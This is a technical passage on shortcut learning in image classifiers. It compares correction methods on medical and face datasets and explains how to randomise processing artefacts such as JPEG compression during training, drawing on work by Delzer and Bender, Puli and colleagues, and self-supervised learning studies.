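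All the datasets except Follicles come in two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue agrees with the label on 98% of the images, as in the hospital example. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the healthy slides come equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the tumour slides come from one of them. Colour alone can give the right answer on only 74% of these slides, so a model can gain more accuracy by using the tissue as well.

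Each of these eight settings has 800 training images and 200 validation images. Every minority group has eight images for training and two for validation. Follicles keeps its natural imbalance, and its smallest group has 93 training images. The test sets are mostly much larger, with at least 400 images per group for Squares, Smiling and Camelyon17. The Follicles test set has only about 150 images in total, so small differences there mean little.

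For each setting, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, from random weights and kept the version with the best ordinary validation accuracy. On symmetric Camelyon17, that version scored 99% on the validation images, but its worst-group accuracy on the test images was 9.2%.

### Two methods that use no explanations

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, for a few passes, on a set with equal numbers of images from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers have learned to detect both the tissue and the colour, and that the last layer merely gives colour too much weight.

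DFR's inventors recommend building its balanced set from images that the network did not see in training. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to work from the same data, so they took the set from the training images instead. In eight of the settings it had only 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already.

DFR can learn little from slides the network has already memorised. The error signal that reaches the last layer is p − y, the predicted probability minus the correct label. For a tumour slide (y = 1), a predicted tumour probability of 0.6 gives a signal of −0.4. If the network has memorised the slide and predicts 0.999, the signal is −0.001, which is 400 times weaker and barely changes the weights.

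Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network to do as well as possible on its worst group. The objective is

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at every step and gives more weight to those with high past losses. It also adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a setting. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of eight and 0.05 for a group of 392, so the small groups get extra weight.

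Memorisation is also a problem for Group DRO. Once the network has memorised the eight purple healthy slides, their loss is close to zero and the algorithm no longer prioritises them. Group DRO therefore needs strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes memorising harder. Developers normally use Group DRO to train a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already memorised the minority images, which probably weakened its effect.

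### Results with correct group labels

The other three methods are the explanation-based ones described earlier. P-ClArC projects out the cue's direction, RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity along it, and CFKD adds counterfactual images with corrected labels. Delzer and Bender also fine-tuned the networks after P-ClArC's projection. All the methods were given correct group labels except CFKD, which doesn't use them. Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst group accuracy, in per cent.

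| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
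| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
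| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings and the second highest in two. Across all nine, it raised this accuracy by a mean of 19.4 points, compared with 14.3 for RR-ClArC, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 6.6 for Group DRO and 4.2 for DFR. It was the only method that helped much on Blond, where the cue is a mixture of hairstyle, make-up, beards and face shape.

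Most of CFKD's lead comes from the squares and the faces. Over the three medical settings, its mean average group accuracy was 79.3%, only 1.7 points above Group DRO's. Its mean worst group accuracy was 49.6%, the lowest of the five methods, compared with 65.4% for Group DRO. On these figures, a hospital that cares most about the patients its model serves worst would have reason to prefer Group DRO. However, Delzer and Bender chose the models by average accuracy, and the worst-group figures might have been different if they had optimised for worst-group accuracy.

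CFKD failed most clearly on asymmetric Camelyon17, where the average stayed at 75.4% but the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not tell what had gone wrong. The counterfactuals they inspected changed the cells in some slides and the colour in others, as they would expect.

DFR had the best average there and came second on Follicles. For retraining, it had 372 balanced Follicles images, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, so there were still errors to learn from.

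### When SpRAy supplies the labels

Real datasets rarely come with labels for the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters attribution maps. They got usable labels in five of the nine settings. The four failures were asymmetric Smiling, both versions of Blond and symmetric Camelyon17. (One sentence in their paper lists symmetric Smiling as the dropped version, but their tables of results and label quality both include it and leave out the asymmetric one.)

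In some of the failures, SpRAy found other cues. A few Camelyon17 images from hospital A have a black bar across part of them. All the images with the bar in the symmetric sample happened to be healthy, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour. In Blond, it often grouped the faces by background colour. These cues might interest an auditor, but finding them doesn't help to label the cue that the developer wants to correct.

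The successes took a lot of work because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. Delzer and Bender tried many layers and settings, plotted the results and drew the clusters by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone without that knowledge could have found the same clusters.

The table shows how average group accuracy changed when SpRAy's labels replaced the correct ones. The second column gives the share of images in SpRAy's minority groups that had the right cue label.

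| Setting | Minority labels correct | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% and 82% | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20% and 58% | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 82% | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
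| Follicles | 76% and 63% | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

On Follicles, RR-ClArC scored below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, the damage was worse than the averages suggest. Worst-group accuracy there was 42.1% before correction. Group DRO raised it to 75.6% with correct labels but lowered it to 38.6% with SpRAy's labels, and P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also lowered it. Correcting a model with poor labels can therefore reduce accuracy for the group the correction was meant to help.

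On Squares, RR-ClArC's score rose by 7.2 points in one version and P-ClArC's fell by 9.0 in the other. Delzer and Bender attribute these swings mainly to how they had to choose the final model. Bad labels can't explain them, because SpRAy's labels were almost perfect.

### Choosing a model on two images per group

A developer normally tries many configurations and keeps the model with the best validation score. Here the score was average group accuracy, and the validation set had only two images in each minority group. In the symmetric settings, one minority image moves the average by 12.5 percentage points and one majority image moves it by about 0.26, so the choice of model depends largely on the four minority images.

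The validation score can be far from the test score. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network got both validation images right in one minority group and both wrong in the other, which gave a validation average of 75.0%. Its average on the 6,800 test slides was 55.3%.

Searching over many settings makes this worse. For P-ClArC, 13 possible layers, two choices of class and two kinds of concept vector already give 52 combinations. Suppose all 52 produce poor models that each get only 30% of minority images right. Each model then has a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of getting all four minority validation images right. If the models made mistakes independently, the chance that at least one model got all four right would be about 34%. In an asymmetric setting, with only two minority images, the chance of at least one perfect score would be over 99%. A good model that gets 90% of minority images right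 would still miss at least one of the four about a third of the time. Real models share many mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

On asymmetric Blond, Delzer and Bender had to select a worse P-ClArC model because the validation score was highest at layer 1, while the method worked best on the test images at layer 6. On Follicles, swapping the chosen classifier-based vector for a covariance-based one would have raised P-ClArC's test average from 76.6% to 81.1%. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's noisy labels, one of RR-ClArC's 20 top-ranked models did about as well on the test images as the best model with correct labels. The noisy labels made this model impossible to recognise, because another model, which reached only 57.0%, had a higher validation score.

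RR-ClArC was the worst affected because small changes to its settings caused large changes in accuracy, and the penalty strength alone ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. Group DRO's results were steadier, probably in part because it had little to tune besides weight decay. CFKD selects models by feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, so it does not use group accuracies.

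### How far to trust the ranking

This comparison is not independent evidence for CFKD. Bender developed the method, and both researchers co-wrote the 2025 paper that extended it. That paper already contains the same CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC averages for the four symmetric settings and Follicles, so these are apparently the same runs.

The DFR averages mostly differ between the two papers, which gives some idea of the noise. On symmetric Camelyon17, both papers report 55.3% for the uncorrected network, but DFR reaches 71.9% in the 2025 paper and 63.2% in the 2026 one. On Follicles, DFR reaches 73.3% in the 2025 paper and 82.7% in the 2026 one. Many of the gaps between methods in the results table are smaller than these differences, and the table comes from one trained network per setting, with no repeated runs.

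CFKD also had the advantage of an oracle teacher trained on data with equal groups. DFR needs that kind of data, but Delzer and Bender withheld extra images from it because they considered them an unfair advantage. It would have been fairer to give DFR the teacher's training set, or to use human teachers throughout. CFKD made four counterfactuals for every training and validation image, so a person would have had to judge about 4,000 pairs in each of the eight smaller settings. Bender and colleagues tested human teachers only on Squares, with a weaker correlation.

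The design also put CFKD at a disadvantage by running it close to its default settings, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC had extensive searches and correct labels. Having more images doesn't alone explain CFKD's gains. When Bender and colleagues used a similar generator to vary the training images without a teacher's feedback, average group accuracy stayed the same on Blond, Camelyon17 and Follicles.

CFKD's lead over DFR may be smaller for pretrained networks. On symmetric Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues found that CFKD beat DFR by 6.8 points with the ResNet-18, but by only about 2 points with UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images. CFKD probably works well when data are scarce, at least on simple images and faces, but the evidence that it is the best choice for medical images is weak.

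### Larger datasets and simpler remedies

Delzer and Bender cite several earlier benchmarks with mixed results. In some, ordinary training did as well as or better than the leading correction methods. As far as they know, none of these benchmarks included CFKD or RR-ClArC.

More recently, Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ordinary training with simple rebalancing and with methods that separate the cue from the task inside the network. They used tens of thousands of images per dataset. One task was to sort digits, with line thickness as the cue, and another was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. The third was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in retinal scans. Its cue was a pipeline artefact, a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail to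 imitate scanner noise. In each training set, the cue agreed with the label on 95% of the images.

Rebalancing here means showing the network the rare combinations more often. The separation methods split the network's internal representation into two halves, z₁ for the task and z₂ for the cue, and train with the loss

L = L_cls + λ D(z₁, z₂).

L_cls is the classification error for both the task and the cue, and D measures how strongly the two halves depend on each other. D can be distance correlation, which is zero only if the halves are independent, or an estimate of mutual information, which a second network has to learn during training.

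Müller and Berens tested each method on an inverted test set, in which the cue points to the wrong answer 95% of the time. The first figure in each cell is the AUC as a percentage, with its spread over five training runs. The second is the percentage of images for which a simple classifier could still predict the cue from the task half. Random guessing would give 50% on both measures.

| Training method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
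|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 ± 3; 80% | 46 ± 4; 85% | 74 ± 15; 84% |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0; 84% | 84 ± 5; 67% | 90 ± 9; 80% |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1; 64% | 49 ± 9; 76% | 88 ± 5; 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 ± 0; 52% | 85 ± 4; 54% | 98 ± 0; 55% |
| Mutual information | 98 ± 1; 48% | 85 ± 3; 52% | 97 ± 1; 53% |

Rebalancing alone almost matched the best methods on the digits and X-rays. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation improved the result and made it much more stable. The mutual information method did about as well but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

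This seems to conflict with DFR's weak results, because DFR also rebalances. The difference is most likely due to the amount of data, since the rare combinations in these larger datasets contain far more variety than eight images can. It may also matter that rebalancing trained the whole network, while DFR changed only the last layer. Delzer and Bender did not test plain rebalancing of the whole network, so we can't tell from their results how it would have compared.

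The benefit of correction also depends on the strength of the correlation. On the digits, none of the methods improved much on ordinary training until the cue agreed with the label on more than 85% of the training images. On the retinal scans, the gains appeared at around 90%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70 to 85%. A developer whose data contains a moderate correlation may gain little from correcting the model, but has to test the correction to find out.

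### A test protocol for corrected models

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who has identified a cue and wants to know whether a correction worked:

1. Set aside a test set before correcting anything, with as many images as possible from the rare groups. The standard error of a group's accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of images. At 80% accuracy, this is 28 points for two images, 8 for 25 and 4 for 100. If the rare groups are too small, collecting more of those images is probably worth more than a better correction method.
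2. Check the cue labels by eye, starting with the rare groups in the validation data. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned only 42 images to the two minority groups, and a person could have checked them in a few minutes.
3. Write down a short list of settings to try, and choose among them by cross-validation, which uses each image for validation once. With 1,000 images in the symmetric proportions, this gives ten validation images per minority group instead of two.
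4. Run ordinary training, rebalancing and Group DRO on the same data. A more complicated method should beat them by more than the variation between training runs.
5. Repeat the training from several random starts and report the accuracy of every group. If the worst group has become worse, a steady or higher average is not a good reason to deploy the model.
6. Test on an inverted set as well as a balanced one. On the chest X-rays, the ordinary network scored 79% on both the original and the balanced test sets, and only the inverted set made it collapse. If the rare groups are too small for this, change the cue in existing images, for instance by recolouring the slides.
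7. Measure whether a simple classifier can still read the cue from the network's representation. A high score is a reason for further tests but doesn't prove that the correction failed. After rebalancing on the digits, the cue was still readable 84% of the time, yet the network did well on the inverted set.
8. Search the corrected model for other cues, and test it on images from a new source. Müller and Berens cite work on COVID-19 X-rays which warns that a network can switch to another shortcut after losing the first.

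## Randomising processing artefacts during training

The methods that Delzer and Bender compared all correct for a cue that somebody has already found. Pipeline artefacts allow a more direct approach. A developer who knows that the two hospitals compress their slides differently can recompress every slide at a random quality before training any model.

### How much an artefact reveals about the label

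An artefact can predict the label by itself only while the two are statistically dependent, meaning that knowing one changes the odds of the other. Mutual information measures the dependence in bits. Suppose that half of the slides show tumours, and that the artefact has two values, low and high compression quality. If low quality goes with tumours and high quality with healthy tissue in a share m of each class, the artefact carries

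I = 1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

bits about the label. One bit would settle the diagnosis, and zero bits would leave it as uncertain as before. At m = 0.9, the artefact carries 0.53 bits.

Now suppose the developer picks half the slides at random and overwrites the artefact in each with a value chosen by a coin toss. The artefact still matches the label in 90% of the untouched slides and in 50% of the overwritten ones, so the overall match is 70%. The table shows what happens as the share of overwritten slides grows.

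| Slides overwritten | Artefact matches the label | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 90% | 54% | 0.005 bits |
| All | 50% | 0 bits |

Overwriting half of the slides removes more than three quarters of the artefact's information about the label, but a network can still learn from what remains. Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition for early training, a cue that matches the label 90% of the time dominates if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the real feature. At 70%, it has to be more than 2.5 times as strong, which a vivid artefact could easily be.

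A weak remaining correlation between an artefact and the label matters more in a larger dataset. Marty and colleagues propose a compression account of learning, in which a cue is worth learning if it saves more bits in encoding the labels than are needed to describe the cue. An artefact that matches the label in 54% of slides can save about 5 bits over 1,000 slides but about 4,600 bits over a million. Overwriting the artefact in every example is therefore safest.

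### Equalising, randomising and pairing

A developer can break the dependence between a processing artefact and the label in three ways. The first, equalising, gives every example the same setting, for instance by saving all slides at JPEG quality 60, so the setting carries no information about the label. But the network trains on only one quality, and its behaviour at other qualities is unpredictable. The developer therefore has to convert all later images to quality 60, which is impossible for a slide that arrives at quality 40 because the lost detail can't be restored.

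Randomising means drawing each example's setting from a range, using the same probabilities for every class. The network is trained on healthy and cancerous tissue at every quality in the range, and later images within that range need no conversion. The drawbacks are that some training images lose detail and the network has to learn the task at several qualities instead of one.

Pairing passes the same example through several settings and keeps its label. A pink slide of healthy tissue might appear at qualities 50, 70 and 90, always labelled "healthy". As long as every class goes through the same settings, the artefact matches the label no more often than chance. Pairing also makes it possible to penalise the network directly for changing its answer. If f is the predicted tumour probability, and x₁ and x₂ are two versions of a slide, the developer can add

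λ (f(x₁) − f(x₂))²

to the training loss. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 for the same tissue would add 0.09λ. Randomising alone includes no such penalty, and the network can go on responding to the artefact after it has stopped predicting the label.

### Why an independent artefact can still affect predictions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, work out when this response is harmful. They call a variable such as compression quality or image background a nuisance. They write y for the label, z for the nuisance and x for the image, and consider a family of datasets

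p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) p_D(z | y) p(x | y, z).

The datasets differ only in the middle factor, which is how often each nuisance value occurs with each label. For the hospital slides, tumours are equally common in every dataset and a given tissue at a given quality always produces the same kind of image, but the link between tumours and low quality varies between datasets.

The nuisance-randomised distribution replaces the middle factor with one that ignores the label:

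p⊥(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) p_tr(z) p(y),

where p_tr(z) is how often each nuisance value occurs in the training data. Other frequencies also work, provided that every nuisance value the model may meet later has a probability above zero. A developer who randomises qualities between 70 and 95 therefore gets no guarantee for a clinic that uses 40.

Puli and colleagues approximate this distribution either by training a generative model to draw images for any combination of label and nuisance, or by giving each training example the weight p(y) / p_tr(y | z). With balanced classes and a nuisance that matches the label 90% of the time, an example that follows the pattern gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and one that breaks it gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. For many pipeline artefacts, ordinary software can replace the generative model. Recompressing a slide image produces the missing combination of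 label and artefact from real tissue, which weighting can't do.

#### A harmless dependence

A predictor may need information about an artefact even when the artefact is independent of the label. The following example adapts one from the appendix of Puli and colleagues' paper to slides. Suppose the network measures a fine detail of the cells that gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time on lightly compressed slides. Heavy compression removes this detail, so the measurement is then no better than chance. Half of the slides in each class are heavily compressed.

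The best possible tumour probability is then 0.9 or 0.1 for a lightly compressed slide, depending on the measurement, and 0.5 for a heavily compressed one. This prediction depends on compression, although compression is independent of the diagnosis. A network that couldn't detect heavy compression would have to treat every measurement as 70% reliable, and its predictions would provide 0.12 bits of information about the label instead of 0.27. It would be equally accurate overall, but it would assign the same confidence to reliable and unreliable predictions.

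#### A harmful dependence

The dependence does damage when a feature mixes the label with the artefact. Let y be how abnormal the tissue is and z how heavily the slide is compressed, both on scales centred on zero. Suppose abnormal tissue looks both sharper and coarser, while compression makes an image less sharp but coarser. The network then measures

sharpness: x₁ = y − z + noise
coarseness: x₂ = y + z + noise.

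Adding the two measurements cancels z. But if the sharpness measurement is noisier, a network trained on randomised data predicts better by giving coarseness more weight. With the variances from Puli and colleagues' example, the best prediction when y and z are independent is 0.26x₁ + 0.43x₂, which equals 0.70y + 0.17z plus noise.

In the randomised training data, the 0.17z term only adds a little noise. At a new hospital where compression depends on the diagnosis again, it becomes a bias. If z averages −4y, the two terms cancel and the prediction gives no information about the tissue. If the link is stronger, the prediction favours the wrong diagnosis. Puli and colleagues show that a predictor trained on randomised data can do worse than one that ignores the image and uses only the overall frequency of each label. Puli (2024), in *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, gives the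 same warning about balanced data in general.

Their remedy, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), adds a second step. After randomising the nuisance, it trains a representation r(x) to maximise

E[log p(y | r(x))] − λ I([y, r(x)]; z).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises any information that the label and the representation together carry about the nuisance, which pushes the network towards combinations such as x₁ + x₂. In theory, predictions from a representation that satisfies the constraint are never worse than predictions made without the image, however the nuisance and label are related. But the penalty also discourages the harmless dependence described above, and Puli and colleagues prove that this can make predictions worse. Müller and Berens got their strongest results from a similar combination of rebalancing and a penalty.

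### Reversing the association

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD by training on data in which the nuisance matched the label 90% of the time, then reversing the match in the test data. In the coloured digits, the colour was the nuisance, and the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time. In Waterbirds, they treated the border of each photograph as the nuisance. For the chest X-rays, they took 90% of the pneumonia images from one hospital dataset and 90% of the healthy images from another, and again treated the border, which contains no lung, as the nuisance. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in each test.

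| Test | Ordinary training, original match | Ordinary training, reversed | NuRD with weights, reversed | NuRD with generated images, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 68% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 66% | 83% | Not reported |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 37% | 61% | 41% |

On the digits, 75% is the most that a model can reach without using colour. On Waterbirds, a network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 90%, so NuRD recovered most of the loss. On the X-rays, the model improved a lot but is still a poor detector. The border can stand in for the scanner because scanners affect the whole image, but it probably doesn't capture everything that differs between the two datasets. The images were only 32 pixels wide.

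These comparisons are between the complete method and ordinary training, so they do not show how much randomisation would achieve alone. They also show that the generative approach can fail, since on Waterbirds, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones. Puli and colleagues suggest that the small training set may be the cause. A developer who can produce the missing combinations by recompressing or resizing real images avoids this problem.

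### How self-supervised learning ran into artefacts

Researchers met many of these difficulties in self-supervised learning, where a network trains on labels that come from the images themselves. They use the training task only to teach the network features that are useful for other tasks, such as detecting objects, so a shortcut that solves the task without those features defeats the purpose.

#### Chromatic aberration

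Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut two square patches from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second had relative to the first. They expected the network would have to recognise objects to do this, for instance by learning that a cat's ear belongs above its nose. To stop it from relying on lines that continue from one patch into the next, they left a gap of half a patch between them and randomly shifted each patch by up to 7 pixels.

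These precautions were not enough. Some patches that the network represented as similar had nothing in common except their position in the photograph. The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks the green channel towards the centre of the image. The network could use the coloured fringes to locate each patch relative to the lens, and so work out where the patches were relative to each other.

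Doersch and colleagues tried two remedies. Projection equalises the patches by removing the green-magenta component from every pixel. With a = (−1, 2, −1) as the green-magenta direction in red, green and blue, a pixel p becomes

p − (a · p / 6) a.

A greenish pixel (100, 160, 100) has a · p = 120, so the program subtracts 20a = (−20, 40, −20) and leaves the grey (120, 120, 120). The other remedy, colour dropping, keeps one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise. This removes the cue as well as randomising the colour, since a fringe needs at least two channels.

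Projection and colour dropping worked about equally well. After further training on PASCAL VOC, the networks scored 45.7 with projection and 46.3 with colour dropping on object detection (mean average precision, where 100 is perfect). The same architecture trained from scratch scored 39.8.

Some signs of position remained after projection. Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict a patch's coordinates directly. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. After projection the error was 0.321, so about 43% of the advantage remained. Some of that may have come from the image content, since skies are usually at the top. A later remedy in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) blurs the colour information but leaves the brightness sharp, which hides the fringes while keeping more of the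 colour.

#### Jigsaw puzzles

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut photographs into nine tiles, shuffled them and trained a network to identify the arrangement. They listed the possible shortcuts in advance and used a different safeguard for each. They left random gaps between tiles so that edges did not continue from one tile to the next. They normalised every tile to the same average brightness and contrast, because neighbouring tiles tend to be alike in both. Colour jitter shifted each tile's colour channels by up to 2 pixels, so that colour fringes from the lens no longer revealed the tile's position. They also trained on a mixture of 30% greyscale and 70% colour images.

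They then removed three of the safeguards one at a time:

| Safeguards used | Puzzle accuracy | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, normalisation and colour jitter | 88% | 52.6 |
| No gap | 98% | 47.7 |
| No normalisation | 90% | 43.5 |
| No colour jitter | 89% | 51.1 |

Removing any of these measures made the network better at puzzles and worse at detecting objects, but the gain in puzzle accuracy did not indicate how much detection would suffer. Removing the gap raised puzzle accuracy by 10 points and lowered detection by 4.9, whereas removing normalisation raised puzzle accuracy by only 2 points and lowered detection by 9.1. Someone who measured only puzzle accuracy would have had no reason to worry about brightness and contrast.

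Noroozi and Favaro also used a form of pairing. If each photograph produced only one puzzle, the network could memorise where each tile belonged without comparing it with the others. They therefore showed the network an average of 69 different puzzles per photograph, so that each tile appeared in many positions and the network could not predict its position from its content alone.

#### Detecting crops

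In *Dissecting Image Crops*, Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) wanted a network to use lens artefacts to detect cropped photographs, because a patch's position relative to the lens is good evidence of cropping. They still had to remove artefacts from their own processing.

One of their networks received the whole photograph shrunk to a thumbnail. A cropped photograph has fewer pixels than the original, so the software shrinks it less to reach the same size, and this leaves different traces. They cite earlier work showing that a network can easily distinguish images that were 2,048 pixels wide before shrinking from those that were 1,536, even if the program picks the interpolation method (the rule for calculating new pixels) at random.

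They therefore resized every image three times, to random widths and slightly random proportions, with a random interpolation method, before making the thumbnail. To check the result, they rescaled uncropped images to the size that cropping would have produced. The thumbnail network's accuracy fell to chance (50%), so it could no longer use the original size.

Two more shortcuts then appeared. When Van Hoorick and Vondrick gave the network both the thumbnail and 16 full-resolution patches, it could compare their scales, because a patch covers more of a cropped photograph. Adding another random resize before cutting out the patches fixed this. The network also did suspiciously well in training, but not in validation, when every patch in a batch came from the same position. They suspect the cause was a layer that normalises each batch as a whole, which passes information between examples. Mixing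 positions within each batch fixed the problem. Neither cue was a property of a single image file, so checking a list of file settings would not have revealed them.

### A procedure for randomising a pipeline

A developer can build on this experience as follows.

1. **List every step of the pipeline, by source and by class.** The list should run from capture to the array of numbers that enters the network, including any processing that the training code does itself. For the two hospitals, it might look like this:

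| Step | Hospital A, mostly healthy | Hospital B, mostly tumours | Can software redo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staining | Laboratory A's protocol | Laboratory B's protocol | It can only imitate it |
| Scanning | Scanner A | Scanner B | It can only imitate it |
| Resizing | Halved | None | Yes |
| Compression | JPEG quality 90 | JPEG quality 60 | Yes, but not to recover lost detail |

2. **Try to predict the label from the settings alone.** A decision tree or another small classifier can use the file size, dimensions, compression quality and device name, with no access to the pixels. With balanced classes, an accuracy clearly above 50% on held-out files means that the settings reveal the label. In the two-hospital data, the name of the hospital gives 98%. A similar test on pixels that contain nothing relevant to the task, such as the blank glass around the tissue, can detect artefacts that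 nobody recorded. This is the reasoning behind Puli and colleagues' use of X-ray borders.

3. **Choose ranges that cover deployment.** They should include the settings of every current source and any that the model is likely to meet later. Very strong compression can destroy details that the diagnosis depends on, so the developer should check that an expert can still do the task at the extremes. In a few tasks, such as detecting generated images, the artefact is part of the evidence and randomising it may be a mistake.

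4. **Draw the settings separately for each example, in the same way for every class.** It is better to draw them afresh each time the network sees the example than to save one processed copy. With a two-valued artefact and one draw per slide, the match with the label will typically miss 50% by about 1.6 points for 1,000 slides, but by 11 points for 20. Fresh draws average this out. Repeating the test in step 2 with the new settings will catch programming errors, such as a random seed that depends on the class folder.

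5. **Test with the association reversed.** If low quality went with tumours in the original data, the developer should prepare test images in which it goes with healthy tissue, starting from the least processed files available. Counting the answers that change after recompression, as in an audit, is also worthwhile because it needs no labels. The developer should choose between models on randomised validation data, since the original validation images still reward the artefact.

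### Traces that survive reprocessing

A new JPEG compression artefact often doesn't completely replace the old one, contrary to the assumption in the calculation at the start of this section. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by a set of frequency coefficients, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step, which is larger at lower quality.

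Suppose the first compression uses a step of 10 for one coefficient, leaving only the values 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and so on. Recompressing with a step of 3 turns these into 0, 9, 21, 30 and 39. An image compressed only once, with a step of 3, would also contain 3, 6, 12 and the other multiples of 3. These missing values reveal the earlier compression, even though both files have the same nominal quality. Van Hoorick and Vondrick mention forensic studies that use the regularity and alignment of JPEG blocks as evidence of cropping.

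Overwriting removes less information if a trace of the original artefact survives. In the example with half of the slides overwritten, a network that can detect which ones were overwritten can ignore the artefact in those and use the 90% match in the rest. This gives it an average of 0.27 bits instead of 0.12. If the old trace remains fully readable under the new one, even overwriting every slide removes none of that information.

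The best solution is to use uncompressed originals, where they exist. If hospital B kept only its quality 60 files, the developer can first compress hospital A's slides to quality 60 with the same software, and then randomise both sets. This gives the two sets similar histories, but A's slides lose some detail. Repeated random resizing, as in the crop detector, may also blur the earlier traces. Van Hoorick and Vondrick's control test is a good model for checking the result, because it changes only the processing and measures whether the network can still detect the difference.

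### Steps that cannot be rerun

Software can't recapture an image. Puli and colleagues note that scanners alter the whole X-ray, so isolating the lungs does not remove the scanner's effects. A program can shift slide colours from pink to purple, but this imitates only the differences someone has measured. The laboratory could pair images at capture by putting the same glass slides through both scanners. It can't easily do the same with staining, and X-raying patients twice just for training data would be hard to justify.

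Some artefacts are easier to add than to remove. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) describes adding rulers and dark frames to training photographs of skin lesions with a set probability. Adding an artefact is weaker than overwriting it, because photographs that already have a ruler keep it. If rulers appear in 20% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones, adding a ruler to half of the images without one raises the shares to 60% and 52.5%. This halves the gap from 15 points to 7.5, but the gap closes completely only when every image has a ruler. The developer has then equalised the artefact instead of randomising it, and the network has no training examples without a ruler.

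Randomisation also doesn't remove artefacts that the developer didn't choose to randomise. In the crop detector, removing colour from the test photographs eliminated the coloured fringes, but the patch network still located patches correctly 15% of the time, compared with 21% in colour and 6% by chance. Van Hoorick and Vondrick attribute the remaining accuracy above chance mainly to darkening towards the corners of photographs and to the habits of photographers. Randomising only the colour channels during training would have left both of these cues in place.

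### Artefacts that augmentation adds

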